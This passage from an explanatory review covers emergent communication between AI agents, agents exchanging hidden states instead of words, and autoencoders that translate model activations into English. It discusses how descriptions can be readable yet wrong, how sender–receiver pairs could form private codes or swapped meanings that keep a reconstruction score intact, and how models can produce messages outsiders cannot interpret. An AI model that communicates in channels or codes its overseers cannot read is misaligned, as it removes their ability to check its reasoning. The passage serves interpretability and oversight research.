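Noise at the sensitive moments did about as much damage as noise throughout, so the test had found nearly all the moments that mattered. The test worked less well for four-symbol messages in the collecting game, where noise had a similar effect at sensitive moments and at other moments. In the ball game, a probe restricted to sensitive moments correctly identified the higher player from the messages 68% to 72% of the time. The messages may plausibly convey which player is higher, but the researchers did not check this by editing the players' positions.

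Editing single positions can show more about how a message divides up its content. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a receiver had to combine information about elasticity from one sender with information about friction from another. Disrupting the elasticity position in one message lowered accuracy by 14.7%, and disrupting the friction position in the other lowered it by 15.2%. Disrupting the remaining positions lowered it by only 2.9% and 0.4%. This uneven pattern is evidence against a mixed code like the match code, in which the receiver needs both symbols to work out the colour.

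Showing that a message affects the receiver doesn't show what the message means. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an experiment that swaps messages while keeping the rest of the receiver's situation fixed, and states that the result does not establish that the messages have a meaning humans can interpret. In the even-or-odd code for 16 objects, for example, the one symbol affects the receiver's choice without standing for any single attribute.

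### Edits that change too much

Lowe and colleagues warn against switching off the channel after training. Networks react unpredictably to inputs unlike those they trained on, so a receiver might fail when all its messages become zeros even if the messages had never helped it. Wolff and colleagues' collecting game may show a related effect. They report that players with noise in the channel did worse than those trained without any channel. Part of the drop in performance must have come from relying on misleading messages, so the total drop overstates how much the real messages had contributed.

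Replacing a message with another that the sender actually uses reduces this problem. *Auditability Is Not One Property* does this by shuffling messages between situations. Changing pictures requires the same caution. Recolouring a yellow circle blue usually makes it darker, and enlarging a cube changes how much of the background is visible. If the message changes, the sender may have responded to brightness or background rather than colour or size. A researcher can test whether brightness matters by changing it alone, or by using several shades of each colour so that some blue objects are lighter than some yellow ones.

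Correlations in the training data set a firmer limit on what changing an attribute can show. If 80% of circles are red, the sender has seen blue circles in training, so recolouring a red one is a fair test. If every circle had been red and every square blue, a blue circle would be new to the sender. The sender's message about it would show how the sender extends its code to unfamiliar objects, but not whether a symbol used for red circles had meant "red" or "circle" during training, because the two always occurred together.

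## Whether the problem carries over to language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started with meaningless symbols, so any match with human attributes had to come from the game. Agents built on language models have English words for colour and shape before the first round, and already use them much as people do. One view is that this removes the mismatch, because the agents take their concepts from human text. The other is that English is only a starting point, because a tight limit on message length or further training can give the words new uses, and agents that exchange raw activations, the lists of numbers a network computes internally, don't use words at all.

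### Invented words with English definitions

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models that accept both pictures and text play a discrimination game in which both agents saw all ten candidate pictures. The pictures were flags, everyday photographs or 3D scenes of simple objects. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and three other models, which they instructed but did not train on the game.

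When asked simply to describe the target, GPT-4o rarely invented words unless it was limited to one word. Under that limit, it invented 46% of its words for flags, 14% for photographs and 64% for 3D scenes. The meanings of some, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", are easier to guess than those of others, such as "Varok".

In another condition, the sender had to invent a concise language for the ten pictures, and the receiver got a dictionary for it. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o pairs found the right flag 89% of the time using the invented language and 79% using ordinary language. Carmeli and colleagues report a consistent advantage for the invented language on flags and photographs, but not on the 3D scenes.

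GPT-4o's dictionaries had 10.6 entries on average, or about one per picture. "Sunface", for example, meant "A sun with a face on a light blue and white striped background." This is closer to a name for one flag than a word for an attribute, so a language of such words would probably score poorly against a list of colours and shapes. But its definition is entirely in human terms. A few words in the 3D scenes had a more regular structure. For example, a "snarp" was a "zorp" close to a "plok", where a zorp was a matte cylinder and a plok was a small cube.

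Outsiders had more trouble understanding the new language. A GPT-4o receiver that didn't know about it was 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on flags and 30 to 40 points less accurate on 3D scenes. Fifteen people who tried to identify flags from single invented words, without the dictionary, were right 43% of the time, compared with 85% for five-word descriptions in ordinary English and 10% for guessing. Part of that drop must come from the shorter descriptions, since limiting GPT-4o to one word instead of five lowered its accuracy on flags from 94% to 78% even without a special language. But a GPT-4o receiver got 71% right from the invented words alone, so the model was much better than people at interpreting its own kind of invented word. When instructed to, the models could also produce descriptions that outside observers found hard to interpret.

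### Success without a shared shorthand

People who keep referring to the same odd shape soon settle on a short name for it, an agreement psychologists call a conceptual pact. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether pairs of GPT-5 agents do the same. In each round, one agent described a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other had to find it on a board of 20. The researchers compared 45 pairs of agents with recordings of 42 pairs of people.

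The agents found the right piece in 95% of rounds, but their descriptions hardly got shorter. Late in a session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. For example, an agent would write "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch" for a piece that a person might call "the batman".

About 98% of the agents' turns contained wording that both partners used. To find out whether this came from their shared history, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching rounds from different pairs that described the same piece at a similar stage. The figure for these artificial pairs was also 98%. Among people, about a fifth of turns in real pairs contained shared wording, but very few in artificial pairs did.

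The agents' turns averaged about 59 words, compared with seven for people, so two descriptions of the same piece were almost certain to overlap, and shared history could hardly increase that overlap. The fact that the agents' descriptions did not get shorter is better evidence that they formed no pacts, although the task did not penalize length. The agents also had less opportunity to form pacts. They referred to each piece 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, because a session ended as soon as an agent gave away the target's label.

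This failure is reassuring about what a code encodes, because the agents described the pieces in ordinary terms that any English speaker could follow. Choosing among 20 pieces takes only about 4.3 bits, and the GPT-5 agents kept sending far more than that. The small networks that Kharitonov and colleagues trained tended to discard information the receiver didn't need. But training made those networks economize, and neither the GPT-5 agents nor the agents that invented words for flags received any training on their game.

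### Sending activations instead of words

Before choosing each word, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, cite estimates that a word carries about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000. Those figures describe capacity, not how much useful information a message contains. Their system, Interlat, sends hidden states directly:

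1. The sender writes a plan for a task, and the system records the last hidden state before each word.
2. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these states into a form the receiver can use.
3. The system inserts the results into the receiver's input, where the words of a message would normally go.
4. The receiver chooses its actions.

In simulated household tasks of familiar types, a receiver based on the Qwen2.5-7B model succeeded 70.5% of the time when sent hidden states, 64.3% when sent the plan in words, and 62.1% with no message. Its success rate was only 61.4% when the hidden states came from a different task, which is good evidence that it used the messages' content. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar tasks, where the receiver succeeded 65.4% of the time with the real hidden states and 64.9% with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance.

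To get the receiver to use the messages, Du and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards it for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task. Without this term, success on familiar tasks fell to 58.8%, and they conclude that the receiver had learned to ignore the messages. Lowe and colleagues found the same failure in much simpler agents. Another term in Du and colleagues' loss keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make from the English plan, so human language still influences how it uses the message vectors.

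In a full-length message, each vector corresponds to a word in a plan that a person can read. Du and colleagues also trained a sender to produce as few as eight vectors without writing any words, and the receiver still completed 66.4% of familiar tasks. These shorter messages have no accompanying plan, and the researchers acknowledge that people cannot read the vectors directly.

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines a system of four agents that exchange hidden states while solving mathematics, science and programming problems. A linear classifier could identify the task and each agent's role almost perfectly from the hidden states. The states also contained information about whether an answer was correct, but so did those of a single agent working alone. The four agents' states left most of the available space unused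 and largely duplicated one another.

The paper concludes that the apparent richness of the channel comes from the underlying model, not from learned coordination. The single agent is a useful control, like an untrained sender in a signalling game. Task and role are categories that people recognize, but the classifier results do not show that the other agents used them.

### Turning activations into English

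If people can't read activations, another network might translate them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of networks to play what amounts to a reconstruction game in English. The sender writes a short description of one activation from a language model, and the receiver rebuilds the activation. Training minimizes

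loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where *h* is the activation, V(h) is the sender's description and R is the receiver. The researchers report the share of the activations' variance that the receiver recovers. It is 0 if the receiver always answers with the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss doesn't require a description to be readable or true. The descriptions are readable mainly because, before the game begins, both networks train on summaries that Anthropic's model Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then discourages the sender from drifting too far from this starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some senders began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

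The finished descriptions are readable but often wrong in their details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that for the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details.

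### The relabelling argument

Denamganaï proved that a reconstruction score, however high, cannot guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. Let σ be a rule that replaces every possible text with another and never gives two texts the same replacement. It might swap "Python" and "JavaScript" wherever they occur. Now let the sender apply σ to each description, and let the receiver undo it before reading:

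(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The operation to the right of ∘ happens first. The rewording and its reversal cancel, so the new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as the old one did.

| | Original pair | Relabelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Help with Python | Help with Python |
| Description | "The user wants help with Python" | "The user wants help with JavaScript" |
| Text after the receiver undoes σ | "The user wants help with Python" | "The user wants help with Python" |
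| Reconstruction score | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| What a person concludes | Python | JavaScript |

A person's success does change. Denamganaï shows that someone who reads the relabelled descriptions normally will score the same as someone who reads the originals with the meanings swapped:

score of reader M on σ ∘ V = score of reader M ∘ σ on V

Success therefore depends on whether the reader shares a convention with the pair, as in the smallest signalling game. But unlike Quine's linguist, a reader who has the conversation can look up which programming language it was about.

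The proof limits what we can conclude from a reconstruction score, but it doesn't imply that training will produce such swaps. A wholesale relabelling is unlikely because training starts from ordinary summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and found that reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but these tests wouldn't detect a swap of "Python" and "JavaScript", because the wrong name would remain after translation and the receiver could still reverse it.

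Zhang and Turner tested how much reconstruction depends on true descriptions. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from Claude's normal summaries and another from summaries that Claude had made deliberately false. The first recovered 70% of the variance and the second recovered 68%. A judge rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible and 0.7% of the second's.

The false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, so this was not a pure relabelling. That word may account for much of the result, since an autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the end of the text recovered 67% of the variance.

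Training removed content that was useless to the receiver. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions in fewer than 100 training steps. Because the sentence never changed, it couldn't help the receiver distinguish one activation from another. A false claim can still help the receiver do this if it varies with the activation in a way the receiver can learn.

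### Recognizing the conversation but not the true account

Denamganaï then measured what readers could learn from existing autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The activations came from near the end of 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. The test had four steps:

1. A language model read the conversation and wrote a short, true account of one aspect, such as its topic or what the user asked for.
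2. The same model edited this account into as many as eight false ones, each with one or two claims changed. In one, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one.
3. Filters discarded a false account if its new words occurred in the conversation, or if a judge that had read the conversation failed to reject it.
4. A reader used the description of the activation to rank the accounts. Its score was the share of false accounts that it placed below the true one.

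An edited account can sound slightly unnatural, so a reader might beat chance without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation and calculated

gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence)

A language model acting as judge scored 0.615 with the right Qwen descriptions and 0.563 with the wrong ones. The gain of 0.052 is 12% of the 0.437 between the lower score and a perfect score of 1.

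Recognizing the right conversation was much easier, with typical gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The next table gives Qwen's gains against the edited accounts. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, so a reader can't succeed just by preferring the original wording.

| Reader | Evidence | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
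| Language-model judge | Description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The autoencoder's own receiver | Description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's receiver | Description | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

Only the judge's gains remained statistically significant after paraphrasing. The other readers had apparently responded to the wording of the true account rather than its claims. With Gemma's descriptions, the judge gained about 25% in both versions, twice as much but still far less than it gained from the conversation. Two other methods of turning activations into text did no better. The judge gained 19% from an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and at most 7% from a list of the words the activation most strongly suggested.

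Factors other than the sender's failure contribute to the gap between the description and the conversation. The false accounts had been filtered to keep only those a judge could reject by reading the conversation, which partly guaranteed a high score from the conversation. Some of the detail missing from the description may also have been missing from the activation, which comes from a single point near the end. The linear probe, applied directly to that activation, did no better than readers of the description.

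### Testing for a private code

The sender and receiver might have developed a private code, with details in the descriptions that only that receiver could decode. Denamganaï tested this by giving each autoencoder's descriptions to the other's receiver, which had never trained with that sender. If Qwen's pair had a private code, Gemma's receiver should have done worse on Qwen's descriptions. With the original wording, the two receivers' gains differed by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

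Gemma's pair did seem to share a private code, because its receiver gained 12 points more than Qwen's from the same descriptions. But the advantage reversed when the true account was paraphrased, and Denamganaï could not explain why. Neither receiver came close to reliably separating true accounts from false ones, so private codes do not explain the overall failure.

Exchanging receivers would not reveal a convention that both autoencoders shared, and they could well share one if both learned from similar summaries. But a shared convention wouldn't explain why each sender's own receiver did so poorly, since that receiver would have learned the convention.

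### Information that never reached the description

In a second experiment, Denamganaï gave the two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. These two cases look the same in the conversation. Telling them apart requires a separate run without the hint, which the readers never saw.

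A linear probe on the activation ranked a case where the hint had mattered above one where it hadn't 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. Yet none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. They described the question and the fact that the model was about to answer. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%.

Unlike the test with edited accounts, this one shows where the information was lost. It was in the activation, but the sender left it out of the description. The result covers only one kind of question and one position in the text, so descriptions from another position might have mentioned the hint. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an influence on the model is absent just because a description doesn't mention it.

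### Checking what a readable message claims

Researchers are more likely to ask what an unfamiliar symbol means than what an English sentence means, because the sentence already seems clear. This makes a false or incomplete sentence easier to accept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several points in a text were more often true, so they recommend giving those claims more weight and reading descriptions for their themes.

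The team also used the descriptions as leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The team suspected faulty training data and later confirmed this by finding examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

Editing a description can test what a particular word in it means. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", had the receiver turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time the rhyme changed as intended, most often to "mouse" or "house". This is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction because it connects the word with what the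 model does. If the autoencoder had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", the edit would have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

Denamganaï proposes changing the training so that the sender is also rewarded when its description helps distinguish a true account from similar false ones. This would encourage the sender to include the details that distinguish them, as happens in a signalling game when distractors differ from the target in only one attribute. It could also discourage relabelling. If the same receiver had to interpret both the sender's descriptions and accounts written in ordinary English, a sender and receiver that swapped the meanings of "Python" and "JavaScript" would start choosing the wrong accounts. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.
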